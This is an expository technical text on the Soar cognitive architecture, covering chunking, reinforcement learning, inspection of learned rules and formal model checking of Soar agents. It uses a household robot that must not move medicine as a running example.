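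The next time the cup leans on the bottle, the rule fires during the proposal phase and Soar drops the cup at step 4, so no tie occurs and no substate appears. The learned rule still relies on R1 to identify the medicine, because R1 made that inference in the topstate, where back-tracing stops. Turning the label away from the camera therefore makes the learned rule fail too.

Soar can learn a permanent rule from a single episode. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird contrasts this with ACT-R, which has to learn a rule several times before using it. Researchers who wanted Soar to match how people learn procedures had to modify it to require this repetition.

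### Learned rules that slow the agent down

Chunking reduces the number of steps Soar takes, but it doesn't always save time. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured eight tasks before and after learning. They counted the actions that rules performed and timed how long Soar took to match rules for each action. In the last three columns of the table, a number above 1 means the measure improved, and a number below 1 means it got worse.

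| Task | Rules learned | Total matching time | Number of actions | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 0.25 | 6.59 | 0.04 |
| Two queens | 3 | 0.32 | 5.21 | 0.06 |
| Grid | 14 | 0.85 | 13.54 | 0.06 |
| Eight Puzzle | 11 | 0.99 | 6.53 | 0.15 |
| Farmer | 14 | 5.04 | 11.09 | 0.45 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 5.16 | 6.20 | 0.83 |
| Water jug | 11 | 5.22 | 9.13 | 0.57 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 10.27 | 11.59 | 0.89 |

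On the magic square, learning cut the number of actions by a factor of more than six, yet five new rules made Soar four times slower overall. The slowdown came from the number of ways a single rule could partly match, not from the number of rules. If a rule looks for a ten-step path between points, and each point has three connections, the matcher may have to consider $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences from one starting point. When Soar searches for a path in a substate, other rules can steer the search towards promising points, but matching is a fixed process that no rule can steer or interrupt.

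The last point matters for safety as well as speed. A robot deliberating in a substate can notice that time is short and settle for a poor choice, but one stuck in a long match can't. Rules that cause such long matches were rare, though. Tambe and colleagues found them in only the first four tasks in the table, among the several dozen in the project's history. To prevent them, they restricted what rules can express, so that the work of matching a rule grows only in proportion to its length. The restriction can require many more rules for the same task, according to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later paper from the same line of work, and an inspector would then have more to read.

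A rule that takes little computation to run can still make behaviour worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom explain in *On the Masking Effect* that an agent that gets a solution from its learned rules may miss a better one that its original reasoning would have found. The agent doesn't reach an impasse, so that reasoning is never triggered.

### What makes a learned rule correct

Older versions of chunking kept the specific values that rules had matched and replaced only object identifiers with variables. The resulting rules were often too narrow to be useful. For example, the Soar manual shows a rule from an agent doing subtraction that applies only when the agent has to take 7 from 0, the next column also holds a 0, and the column after that holds a 5.

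The current method, explanation-based behaviour summarization, comes from Mazin Assanie's 2022 dissertation, *Learning General and Correct Procedural Knowledge in a Cognitive Architecture*. It analyses the original rules along with the values they matched. Soar treats two variables in different rules as the same only if one rule created the element that the other tested, or if a chain of such links connects them, so sharing a value is not enough. Soar keeps a fixed value if one rule supplies it where the next has a variable, or requires it where the previous one had a variable.

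For subtraction, the new method produces a rule for borrowing across a zero that applies whatever the other digits are. The same arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules of the old kind in Soar 9.4 and 8 of the new kind in Soar 9.6. The new rules are much more general, but this result comes from a single agent, and a count of rules doesn't measure whether they are correct. Laird reports from Assanie's tests that the analysis adds minimal overhead and that the performance gains are much greater.

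The Soar manual defines a learned rule as correct if, when Soar prevents the rule from firing, the agent creates a substate, reasons as it did originally and arrives at exactly the same results. A rule is over-general if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would never have occurred. All over-general rules are incorrect, but a rule can be incorrect in other ways too.

This standard checks a rule against the agent's own earlier reasoning, not against the world or what the owner wanted. If the builder wrongly thought that moving the cup would topple the bottle, a chunk that meets the standard preserves that mistake.

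The cup rule shows that even a welcome chunk can change what the agent does. Suppose the table holds only the cup and the bottle, with the cup leaning on the bottle. Before learning, no other action ties with moving the cup, because R3 prohibits moving the bottle and waiting is marked worst. The robot therefore takes the cup without deliberating and knocks over the pills. After learning, the new rule rejects moving the cup, so the robot waits. The new rule is over-general under a strict reading of the manual's definition, because the original reasoning would not have occurred in this situation. It also happens to protect the medicine better than the builder's rules.

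The manual lists several ways in which Soar can still learn incorrect rules, although Laird writes that the redesign ensures correct ones. One involves preferences inside the substate. Soar's designers traditionally assumed that these preferences only made a search more efficient and that the conditions for proposing an operator would include anything essential to the result, but builders don't always write agents that way.

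Suppose the household robot breaks "move plate" into smaller steps, and its builder has added a version of R3 that prohibits pushing medicine aside in the substate. One evening a salt cellar is in the way. Soar proposes pushing it aside, no rule objects, and the arm pushes it. Chunking then stores a rule of this kind:

```
IF the current operator is to move an object
   and a second object is in the arm's way
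THEN write a command to push the second object aside
```

The next evening the pill bottle is in the way. The rule matches as soon as Soar selects "move plate", and the push command goes to the arm. The prohibition doesn't fire because Soar never creates the substate in which it would have fired. An inspector who tested the prohibition before the robot encountered the salt cellar would have seen it work.

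Soar has a setting that includes the relevant preferences in back-tracing, but it is off by default because it reduces performance. It would not help here, because there was no prohibition to trace on the evening with the salt cellar. The builder would have to move the restriction into the proposal rule, so that the rule proposes pushing an object aside only if the topstate does not forbid moving that kind of object. Back-tracing can keep this kind of condition because the condition tests for the absence of something in a higher state.

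A chunk, like a justification, omits tests that something is absent from the substate itself. If the robot approves an operator because its substate contains no note of danger, the learned rule will approve the operator without checking for danger. Soar has a filter that prevents learning from such reasoning, but it is off by default because some agents use these tests harmlessly, and so often that the filter would stop them from learning anything. According to the Soar manual, this was the only filter of its kind available in version 9.6.0.

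A learned rule also does not test for knowledge that was recalled from long-term memory into a substate. Designers can use this deliberately in agents that learn from instructions. Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016) built a Soar model that learns tasks by interacting with an expert, and a rule that worked only while the expert's words were in working memory would be of little use to such an agent. The Soar manual therefore suggests storing the instruction in long-term memory and recalling it into the substate, so that the learned rule works without the instruction. If an agent learned "never move the medicine" this way, the rule would keep operating after the owner withdrew the instruction, and deleting the stored sentence would not change it.

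### Learning from reward

Chunking requires the substate's reasoning to proceed the same way every time. If Soar chose an operator there at random or by numeric preferences, another run could choose differently and return a different result, so a fixed rule would misrepresent the reasoning. Soar checks for such choices during back-tracing and, if it finds any, does not store a rule. The look-ahead that simulated moving the cup would probably fail this check because Soar picked at random which object to evaluate first, even though the order did not affect the answer. Laird mentions plans to accept rules based on such choices once an agent has enough experience to show that the rules are very likely correct.

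Reinforcement learning handles the uncertain choices instead. It doesn't write new conditions but changes the number that an existing rule assigns to an operator. If several of these rules match, Soar adds their numbers together. The total, written $Q(s,a)$, is an estimate of the future reward from selecting operator $a$ in situation $s$. After the operator has been applied, one of the two methods that Soar supports, known as SARSA, updates the estimate as follows:

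$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ is the next operator selected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much later reward counts. The other method, Q-learning, uses the highest-valued operator available next, whether or not the agent selects it.

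Suppose the robot has numeric rules in place of R4. One gives moving the plate a value of 0.60 and another gives moving the cup 0.50. The robot moves the plate, receives a reward of 1, and selects the cup next. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.9, the new value for the plate is:

$$0.60 + 0.2\,[\,1 + 0.9 \times 0.50 - 0.60\,] = 0.77$$

The reward of 1 came from a rule too. Laird explains that rules test features of the state and create rewards there, and that Soar adds them up. The standard architecture has no built-in reward, although an experimental version derived one from a theory of emotion. If the agent also learns in substates, each has its own rewards. The inspector can therefore read what the agent is learning to pursue. For the robot it might be:

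```
IF an object has just reached the cupboard
THEN add a reward of 1
```

This rule doesn't mention medicine. If somebody turns the label away one evening and the robot puts the pills in the cupboard, the robot receives the full reward. Any numeric rule for moving bottles then rises in value. The next day, with the label visible, R3 prohibits moving the bottle, so Soar never uses the learned number, however high it is.

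Laird argues that the priority of symbolic preferences can also make learning faster, because the agent uses trial and error only where its other knowledge leaves a choice open. But the prohibition only blocks the inflated value and doesn't correct it. If the label faces away again, the robot chooses between the bottle and the cup by their learned values, and it is now more likely to choose the bottle first.

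### Inspecting an agent that has learned

With chunking on, the trace gets shorter as the agent gains experience. Before learning, the trace for the leaning cup showed a tie, a substate, a note that the bottle would topple, and a rejection. Afterwards it shows one rule firing. The never-move entry is still there and the rule still tests it, so the goal passes the location test and has a short route to the action. However, the trace no longer includes the note about toppling, so a reader can see that the robot won't move things that lean on medicine but has to guess why leaning matters.

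Soar can keep an explanation of how it learned a rule. Chunking depends on a record of the rules that fired in the substate, and *A Specification of the Soar Cognitive Architecture in Z* (Milnes, 1992) describes two "trace memories" that hold such records in the sixth version of Soar. In the current version, a person can browse these records with the `explain` command and draw them as a graph with `visualize`. According to the Soar manual, the new analysis makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed", and the explainer helps to remedy this.

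The manual's example is a learned rule for moving a robot's gripper above a block. The rule has 14 conditions and 2 actions, and the explainer traces it to five rule firings. For each condition in those firings, the explainer shows which earlier rule created the matching element, or that the element came from a higher state. It also reports whether the reasoning depended on something being absent from the substate and whether Soar had to repair the learned rule. For the cup, the explainer would recover T1 and its note about toppling.

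The explainer makes these detailed records only if someone switches it on before the agent learns. Soar's developers often record every chunk while debugging and report little overhead, so a builder who wants an agent to remain inspectable has little reason not to do the same. A command for listing the constraints behind a rule is not yet implemented. When Soar builds one chunk from another, the earlier chunk appears as a single rule firing, and the inspector must look up its history separately.

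Even a complete record won't keep a learned rule up to date. Tambe and colleagues point out that chunking only adds rules and never deletes or modifies them. If the builder finds a mistake in T1 and corrects it, the chunk compiled from the old T1 remains in memory and fires before the corrected version can. The exclusivity test becomes harder for the same reason. Once the robot has learned the chunk, deleting T2 no longer removes its caution about leaning cups, because the chunk produces the same rejection without T2. The inspector also has to find and remove every rule derived from T2.

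Because the original rules remain, the inspector can test whether a chunk meets the definition of correctness. They can copy the agent, remove the chunk, switch learning off and run the same situation. If the tie returns, the agent reasons through it again in a substate, where the inspector can see the steps and compare the result with the chunk's. For the push rule, this would reveal the fault immediately if the inspector thought to put the pill bottle in the arm's way. The comparison is less reliable if the agent's stored facts have changed since it learned the chunk, or if somebody has edited the original rules.

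Learned numbers have no substate to bring back. The trace shows that a rule gave moving the plate a value of 0.77, but the inspector can't tell from the number which rewards produced it. Deleting the reward rule won't change the next choice, because the rule affected that choice only through past updates. To connect the number with a goal, the inspector would have to consult a log of the rewards and updates, or retrain a copy of the agent with a different reward rule and see whether its choices changed.

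## Formal specification and model checking of Soar agents

A trace or an edited rerun covers only one run. To know that the robot will leave the medicine alone in every situation, an inspector has to reason about all its possible runs together, which requires a mathematical description of what the rules do.

Formally verifying a Soar agent involves two jobs. The first is to specify the architecture, which means writing down exactly what Soar does with any set of rules. The second is to verify the agent, which means proving that its particular rules have a stated property when Soar runs them. The second job depends on the first, because a proof about an agent's rules can be worthless if it relies on a wrong description of how Soar runs them. Different people did the two jobs about 25 years apart, and the later work makes little use of the earlier.

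### The architecture in Z

In January 1990 Milnes and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon set out to re-implement Soar with only a few changes, but gaps in their understanding of the details soon slowed them down. The published papers and the manual were out of date, too abstract to program from, and in places obviously inconsistent with the running system, then version 5.2. Soar's founders contributed to the project, and Milnes reports that writing the specification clarified many details for the founders too.

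The interpretation of preferences, a small part of Soar, already had a formal description in first-order logic, written for version 4.2. After updating it, the group could quickly answer precise questions about that part, and they decided to formalize the rest of Soar too. They chose Z, a specification language built on set theory, which describes a system's possible states and how each operation changes them. Software can check the syntax and types of a Z document but can't run it, so the group had no quick way to debug the specification. Z is also weak at expressing the order of events, which matters a great deal in Soar, so the group had to add state machines to describe the flow of control.

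The finished document (1992) covers all of Soar 6 in detail, including chunking. Milnes admits that it has a "considerable implementation bias". He had wanted a more abstract specification that separated what any version of Soar must do from one way of programming it. But the group also meant to build from the document, and nobody had described Soar at a level between general prose and code. The bias makes an inspector's job harder, because a program that departs from the Z document may be breaking Soar's definition or just doing the same thing another way. The psychologist Richard Cooper and his colleagues later took up this problem when they re-specified Soar in an executable language called Sceptic.

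Milnes hoped the specification would become Soar's definition and developers would revise it before they changed the program. That doesn't seem to have happened. No edition for a later version of Soar appears to exist, and the chunking analysis in Soar 9.6 is quite different from the one in Soar 6.

Researchers who verify Soar agents therefore write their own accounts of the architecture, and may make mistakes. Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues give pseudocode for the decision procedure in *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*. Read literally, it stops and returns an empty set whenever no operator has a require preference, which is the usual case. The error is probably in the pseudocode and not in their software, but they could have checked the pseudocode against a maintained specification if one had existed.

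Work on ACT-R followed a better order. *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) first defines a formal operational model of the architecture, then uses it to derive a translation of ACT-R models into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) reports that this translation made it possible to find deadlocks and wrongly written rules automatically, and to check whether a model can meet its time limits.

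### Writing "the medicine is never moved" as a property

A model checker takes two inputs: a model that lists the system's variables, starting values and possible changes, and a property in temporal logic. In linear temporal logic, $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step of every run, and $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at some step, now or later. The six-rule robot is small enough to write out in the language of nuXmv, a model checker that several of the Soar projects use:

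```
MODULE main
VAR
  plate_out  : boolean;
  bottle_out : boolean;
  cup_out    : boolean;
  label_seen : boolean;
DEFINE
  instruction := TRUE;                    -- the never-move entry
  marked      := label_seen;              -- R1
  prohibited  := marked & instruction;    -- R3
  take_plate  := plate_out;               -- nearest first (R4)
  take_bottle := !plate_out & bottle_out & !prohibited;
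  take_cup    := !plate_out & !take_bottle & cup_out;
ASSIGN
  init(plate_out)  := TRUE;
  init(bottle_out) := TRUE;
  init(cup_out)    := TRUE;
  next(plate_out)  := plate_out  & !take_plate;
  next(bottle_out) := bottle_out & !take_bottle;
  next(cup_out)    := cup_out    & !take_cup;
LTLSPEC G !take_bottle
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and each step stands for one completed movement. The last line is the property, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\mathit{take\_bottle}$: at no step of any run does the robot take the bottle. Nothing in the model controls `label_seen`, so the checker tries both values at every step, as if somebody might turn the bottle at any moment. The property then fails, and the checker returns a run that breaks it:

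| Step | Still on the table | Label visible | Bottle prohibited | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plate, bottle, cup | Yes | Yes | Plate |
| 1 | Bottle, cup | No | No | Bottle (violation) |

This is the hidden-label fault that the inspector thought of earlier. The checker finds it without a hint if the model allows the label to turn out of view. If the inspector adds a line that keeps the label visible, the robot can reach only three arrangements of the table, and the property holds in all of them.

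A slightly different property gives a different verdict on the same rules:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{marked} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathit{take\_bottle})$$

This states that the robot never takes the bottle while it has the bottle marked as medicine. The formula holds even if the label can turn, because R3 prohibits the move whenever R1 has made the mark. An owner who asks whether the robot has been "verified" needs to know whether the checker proved the first formula, which is about the pills, or the second, which is about what the robot knows. Neither formula covers the leaning cup, since the model contains no physics and a bottle can't fall over in it.

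The checker can also help with exclusivity. If the inspector keeps the label visible and sets `instruction` to `FALSE`, the first property fails, which matches the result of the earlier rerun without the never-move entry.

This model has four yes-or-no variables, so it has at most sixteen states. Each additional variable doubles that maximum, and thirty variables allow more than a billion states. Symbolic checkers such as nuXmv avoid listing states one by one, but a large agent can still be too large for them to check. Writing a model of thousands of rules by hand would also be laborious, so the work on Soar has concentrated on automatic translation.

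### From Soar rules to a model checker

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) builds on a translator that Bhattacharyya's group presented in 2018. The translator turns Soar rules into input for Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata. The group tried it on an automated copilot that makes the standard callouts during take-off and responds to an engine failure.

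Each of the copilot's 15 rules became an automaton with two positions, Start and Run. An automaton could move from Start to Run only when its rule's conditions held, and the rule's actions became updates to variables. A separate scheduler controlled when the automata fired and checked after each firing whether the agent had reached its goal. Soar has no such fixed test, so whoever sets up the scheduler has to supply the goal condition. This gives the inspector a second statement of the goal to compare with the rules.

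One property was that the copilot always eventually calls out that the airspeed indicator is working. When the group tried to verify it, Uppaal stopped with an out-of-range error. To keep Soar from reaching an impasse, the group had given the copilot a counter that kept changing its state while nothing was happening, and this counter could grow without limit. No simulated flight had revealed the fault, because some event had always arrived before the counter overflowed. The result is good evidence for the value of model checking, but it also shows how simple the agent was, since the example did not need substates and the counter was there to keep Soar from creating them. The translator handled only two types of preference and no arithmetic. It also could not yet handle attributes with several values, which the household robot would need for listing the objects on its table.

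The 2021 agent is a copilot for an air taxi. If the satellite position disagrees with the other two position sensors, the copilot tells the pilot, who decides whether to switch. It also helps to find another landing site when the first is blocked. The new translator produces nuXmv models in these steps:

1. It collects every variable in the rules and flattens Soar's nested structures into single names. The throttle reading, which Soar stores as part of the flight data on its input link, becomes one variable.
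2. It works out each variable's type, because Soar doesn't declare types, and lists the possible values of the symbolic ones.
3. It sets the starting values and creates a controller that alternates between two states. In *start* the model tests which operators' conditions hold, and in *run* it applies the one selected.
4. It turns each rule into a branch of a case statement. For example, if the agent is in its take-off state, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9, the next operator is "takeoff". If no branch applies, the variable keeps its value.
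5. It puts operators that have a priority at the top of the list and the others at the bottom, because nuXmv uses the first branch that applies.

The fifth step replaces Soar's whole preference system. Bhattacharyya and colleagues state that an operator either has a priority or does not, which leaves no obvious way to express a prohibition or to rank three objects by distance.

The fourth step could cause a subtler error, because the printed algorithm does not separate temporary inferences from lasting changes. If it translated R1 as an ordinary update, the model's robot would keep treating the bottle as medicine after the label turned away. The checker could then approve a robot that picks up the pills when run in Soar itself.

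The group ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the blocked landing. The longest run a query needed was 140 steps. They proved, for example, that the agent does not change sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. They also list nine faults found during the whole process: five in the agent's design, two in the translator and two in the requirements for the agent and the pilot. In one design fault, the throttle rules covered values below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle could rise past its maximum. In another, the agent did not check that the sensor it proposed switching to was reliable.

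The translation faults are more worrying than the design faults. The translator gave a variable for the air brake the wrong type, so every property that should have failed passed. The researchers noticed only because they were also checking properties they expected to fail. An inspector should also check such properties, for instance that the robot never moves the plate.

The group also had to specify how the outside world could behave. They gave nuXmv a template of the aircraft's behaviour, which linked throttle to altitude, for example. Without it, the checker produced runs such as one in which the throttle was fully open and the aircraft stayed on the ground. Excluding that run seems reasonable, but the template also excluded a run in which sensors went wrong and recovered before the agent could diagnose them, which real sensors may well do. Like the line that fixes the robot's label in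 view, the template restricts the runs the checker considers and can hide a real fault.

### Agents that learn

Both translators convert the rules an agent has at the time of translation, so a proof about those rules may not cover rules that chunking adds later. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left learning to future work.

Neogi and colleagues checked an agent after chunking. The agent flies a cargo drone, and what it should do if the drone loses its radio link depends on how many people live below. Over some areas it should turn back after one minute without a link, and over lightly populated ones after eight. The two instructions overlap, so operators tie and Soar creates a substate. From these ties the agent learned to use timers of two and four minutes as well, and to prefer the shorter. In the chunk that Neogi and colleagues print, if Soar has proposed both a two-minute and a four-minute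 timer, the two-minute timer is better. They print the same chunk again as the one that created the four-minute timer, but it only compares timers that already exist.

A chunk has the same form as any other rule, so the group could pass it through the Uppaal translator unchanged. They added a sixth requirement, that learned rules must resolve ties, to the five about the contingency plan. Over 100 runs on a laptop, Uppaal took an average of 1.21 seconds to confirm that a tie occurs and 20.85 seconds to confirm that the best learned solution resolves it. Two timings on one small agent can't establish Neogi and colleagues' conclusion that the approach scales, particularly when the second query took 17 times as long as the first. They also write that their search covers potential learning, but they don't explain how a chunk the agent hasn't yet learned would enter the model.

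The safest way to handle chunks is probably to separate learning from acting. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, outlines a workflow in which one copy of the agent learns offline and a model checker verifies the new rules before the working agent receives them. The household robot, for example, learned its push rule from the salt cellar, and the rule would have pushed the pill bottle aside the next evening. If the model allowed any object to be in the way, the checker would find the bottle case before the rule reached the real arm. The drawback is that the robot can no longer use what it learns immediately.

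Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because it keeps changing the agent's numeric preferences. In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) deal with this by limiting what learning can affect. Their version of the copilot never warns the pilot when a sensor error is in the normal range and always does when the error reaches the safety range. Between the two ranges, it learns whether to warn from the pilot's reactions. The verified requirements cover the two fixed ranges, and the formal model leaves out the learning algorithm. If the copilot learns badly, the pilot gets too many or too few warnings about errors in between, but the copilot should still warn about serious ones.

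The only evidence for the learned part comes from simulation, in which a scripted pilot rewards or penalises each warning. Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences, but their examples are not very consistent. In their table of preferences, the pilot wants no warnings about the inertial sensor, yet the learned score for warning about small errors in it is +0.95. For the laser sensor, the pilot wants warnings at both intermediate levels, yet the score for small errors is −1.00. The scores and the table may come from different set-ups, since the scripted pilot in the experiment followed a single threshold. Either way, the simulation is much weaker evidence than a proof.

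The published checks remain small, and most accounts leave out the figures that would show how the method copes with a larger agent.

| Work | Agent | Rules | What was checked | Size or time | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal translator, 2018 | Take-off copilot | 15 | Callouts and an abandoned take-off | Not given | Substates, most preferences, learning |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2021 | Air-taxi copilot | Not given | 50 queries in nuXmv | Runs of 6 to 140 steps | Substates, most preferences, learning |
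| Neogi and colleagues | Drone with a lost link | Not given | Six requirements in Uppaal | 1.21 s and 20.85 s for the two parts of the sixth | Treatment of future chunks |
| Ganeriwala and colleagues, 2025 | Copilot that learns when to warn | Not given | Requirements on agent and pilot | One two-step counterexample | The learning algorithm |

More ambitious work is still at an early stage. In a 2026 paper, Ganeriwala and colleagues propose a single modelling language that a compiler would translate into Soar, ACT-R and nuXmv. So far they have translated three toy models by hand, including an agent that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, and they found the process tedious and error-prone. They left out chunking and did not run nuXmv on any of the models.

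### Random choices and larger systems

Soar picks at random among indifferent operators. An ordinary model checker can determine only whether a bad outcome is possible, while PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can calculate how likely it is. The Soar project's publication list includes a paper on translating Soar to PRISM, *Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models*, which Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues presented at the 2026 NASA Formal Methods Symposium.

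The household robot shows what such a translation could add. Suppose its builder replaces R4 with a rule that makes all the moves indifferent, and the camera misses the label one time in ten, independently at each decision. At the first choice the robot takes the bottle only if the camera misses the label and the random draw then picks the bottle from three objects, a chance of 1 in 30. At the second choice there are two objects and the chance is 1 in 20. After that only the bottle is left, and the robot takes it the first time the camera fails. The probability that it has moved the medicine within twelve decisions is

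$$1-\frac{29}{30}\times\frac{19}{20}\times\left(\frac{9}{10}\right)^{10}\approx 0.68.$$

With no time limit, the probability is 1. An ordinary checker would report only that the property fails, and would report the same if the camera missed the label once in a million times. The inspector could also enter an agent's learned numeric preferences and calculate how often it would choose each operator, though the result would hold only until the agent next updated them.

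A comparable translation already exists for another kind of agent program. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a script that takes tens of milliseconds to generate a PRISM model, with one variable for each of the agent's beliefs and one for the progress of each plan. One sample query is for the highest probability that the agent will ever carry out "go left" and "go right" at the same time. A Soar translation would need more than this, because the next action in Soar also depends on the combined preferences created by all the matching rules.

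A second 2026 paper on the Soar list, *Compositional Reasoning over System Architectures with Integrated Cognitive Models*, concerns the problem of size. In compositional reasoning, each part of a system has a contract stating what it guarantees under certain assumptions. A checker proves properties of the whole system from the contracts alone, and a separate check has to show that each part meets its contract. For the household robot, Soar's contract might be that it never sends a command to move medicine, and the arm's contract might be that it moves only what Soar specifies. Together, these contracts would prevent the arm from deliberately moving the medicine. A remote control that bypasses Soar would need its own contract.

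Bhattacharyya and colleagues used this method for their copilot, with contracts for both the agent and the human pilot. They proved, for example, that the aircraft keeps its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is faulty. But the contracts matched the Soar rules only approximately. The contracts refer to a recommended sensor, a concept the Soar agent lacked, so the group checked the nearest equivalent of each requirement. The proofs therefore don't establish that the running agent has the top-level property.

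The contract for the pilot assumed that the pilot always answers a warning. Ganeriwala and colleagues later dropped that assumption and found a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the active sensor is unreliable, a reliable one is available, and the pilot does not answer. In the second, the aircraft is still using the unreliable sensor. In their simulated version, the agent switches sensors by itself after five seconds without an answer, as long as the error is within a safety threshold.

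### Agents with explicit goals

Every query in these Soar studies is about variables that stand for inputs, operators and other entries in working memory. If the inspector wants to ask about a goal, they first have to decide which of those variables represents it. Belief-desire-intention agents avoid some of this work. Their programming languages have separate constructs for what the agent believes, what it wants to achieve and what it has committed itself to doing. The model checker AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder, lets a property refer to these directly. For a household robot $r$ written in such a language, the inspector could ask:

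$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathrm{Believes}_r\,\mathit{medicine(bottle)} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Does}_r\,\mathit{move(bottle)}\bigr)$$

Another query could check whether the robot ever has the goal of clearing the table, and the person writing it would not need to know which entry the builder used for that goal. AJPF also runs the agent program itself and explores its possible executions, so there is no separate translation of the rules that could introduce errors. This makes it slow, so researchers keep the part they check small. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) analyse the decision-making component of an autonomous system separately, because models that combine the decisions with the continuous physics scale poorly as the decisions become more complex.

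Explicit goals make the location test easier, but they don't settle the other two tests. AJPF can confirm that the robot has a goal and that it behaves in a certain way, but the goal and the behaviour may still be unrelated. Some instructions also don't become goals. In many of these languages a goal is a state to bring about, such as a clear table, so "never move the medicine" would naturally be written as a condition on the plans for moving things. An inspector who listed the robot's goals would then find the clear table but not the instruction about medicine, and would have to read the plans, much as they had to read R3. Like its Soar counterpart, the formula above doesn't cover medicine that the robot fails to recognise.

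## Whether a fixed architecture constrains behaviour

A proof about a Soar agent no longer applies once the builder replaces the agent's rules, even though Soar itself has not changed. One objection to the whole approach is therefore that, if an agent's rules determine its behaviour, an inspector learns very little from knowing that it runs on Soar. This objection was first raised against Soar as a theory of the human mind, where it is probably most damaging. Part of it still applies when the aim is inspection, although the household robot doesn't need to resemble a person.

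### Almost any behaviour is possible

A builder can program Soar to do almost anything, much as a programmer can with C or Java. The table-clearing robot gives an idea of the scale. It can be in 16 situations, counting whether each of the three objects is still out and whether the camera can see the label on the pills. In each situation it can go for the plate, the bottle or the cup, or wait. A builder could write one rule per situation, each of which proposes and requires a single operator. Even if the robot remembers nothing, rules of this kind can produce any of

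$$4^{16} = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

patterns of behaviour. Four of the situations have the bottle on the table with its label in view, and a pattern respects the owner's instruction only if it avoids the bottle in all four. That holds for $(3/4)^4$ of the patterns, or about 32%. Soar would run the other 68% just as readily.

Taatgen and Anderson, in *Constraints in Cognitive Architectures*, describe a related worry among psychologists, that functionality conflicts with theory. More representations and mechanisms let researchers model more kinds of behaviour, but also make it more likely that several different models will fit the same data. Soar was once one of the more constrained architectures, with one long-term memory, one learning mechanism and only symbolic representations. Its developers have since added more memories, numeric mechanisms and a module for the effects of emotion, so an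 inspector has more places to look for the cause of an action.

Even some limits that seem architectural turn out to depend on knowledge. People can hold only a few unrelated items in mind. Taatgen and Anderson report that Young and Lewis, working with Soar in 1999, explained this limit by what a person's current skills can do in the time available, rather than by a memory with a fixed number of slots. On that account, someone with better skills would have a different limit with the same architecture.

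Some behaviours are easier to write than others, even though a builder could write any of them. Varma borrows an example from the vision scientist David Marr. Base 10 and base 2 can both express every whole number, but powers of 10 are easy to recognise in base 10 and hard to recognise in base 2, and the reverse is true for powers of 2. Soar's preferences make some restrictions similarly easy to express. R3, the rule that prohibits moving medicine, covers every proposal in its state, whichever rule made it. In the version with one rule per situation, the same restriction depends on four separate rules, and an inspector has to check them all. Soar lets the builder use the shorter version but doesn't require it.

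### Predicting an agent without its architecture

Newell's own theory also suggests that if the knowledge level is enough to predict a well-informed agent's behaviour, the architecture "shows through", as Newell and colleagues put it, mostly where it falls short. We would then learn almost nothing about Soar from a robot that works well, and Soar would mainly explain the robot's mistakes.

This is a bigger problem for a psychologist who wants the architecture to explain intelligence than for an inspector, who is concerned with mistakes. The robot that learned its push rule from the salt cellar is an example. An observer who knew only its instruction and its knowledge would predict that it would not push the pill bottle. The observer would also need to know how chunking works to predict that it does.

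An architecture can also rule out some behaviour before anyone supplies the content. In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, Rosenbloom (2025) compares this to Newton's law of gravitation, where the equation is fixed and the masses and distance are the variable content. Even without those values, a physicist knows that larger masses and shorter distances mean a stronger force. Soar permits a few similar predictions. For example, adding a prohibition against an operator can never cause Soar to select that operator in the same state, whatever the other rules are. Such predictions are weak, but they hold for all four billion patterns above.

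### Cooper and Shallice's criticisms

Newell argued that psychology should replace its many small theories with unified theories of cognition, and he offered Soar as a candidate. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, Cooper and Shallice (1995) concluded that he had not dealt with the difficulties that troubled psychology's grand theories of the 1930s, nor with a newer one they call irrelevant specification. They called Soar an impressive body of research with insecure methodological foundations, found it "ill specified as a computational/psychological theory", and judged that the evidence did not support it as a unified theory.

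The evidence at issue in this verdict concerns how people think, so an inspector can mostly set it aside. Rosenbloom, one of Soar's founders, concedes part of the verdict. He writes that Soar has traditionally given up some accuracy for breadth, and defends the trade by arguing that accuracy may be easier to improve later than breadth. He also notes that a model often uses only a small part of an architecture, and a good match with the data then supports only that part. The same caution applies to formal verification. The proofs for the verified air-taxi copilot are no evidence about how Soar handles substates, because the copilot did not use them.

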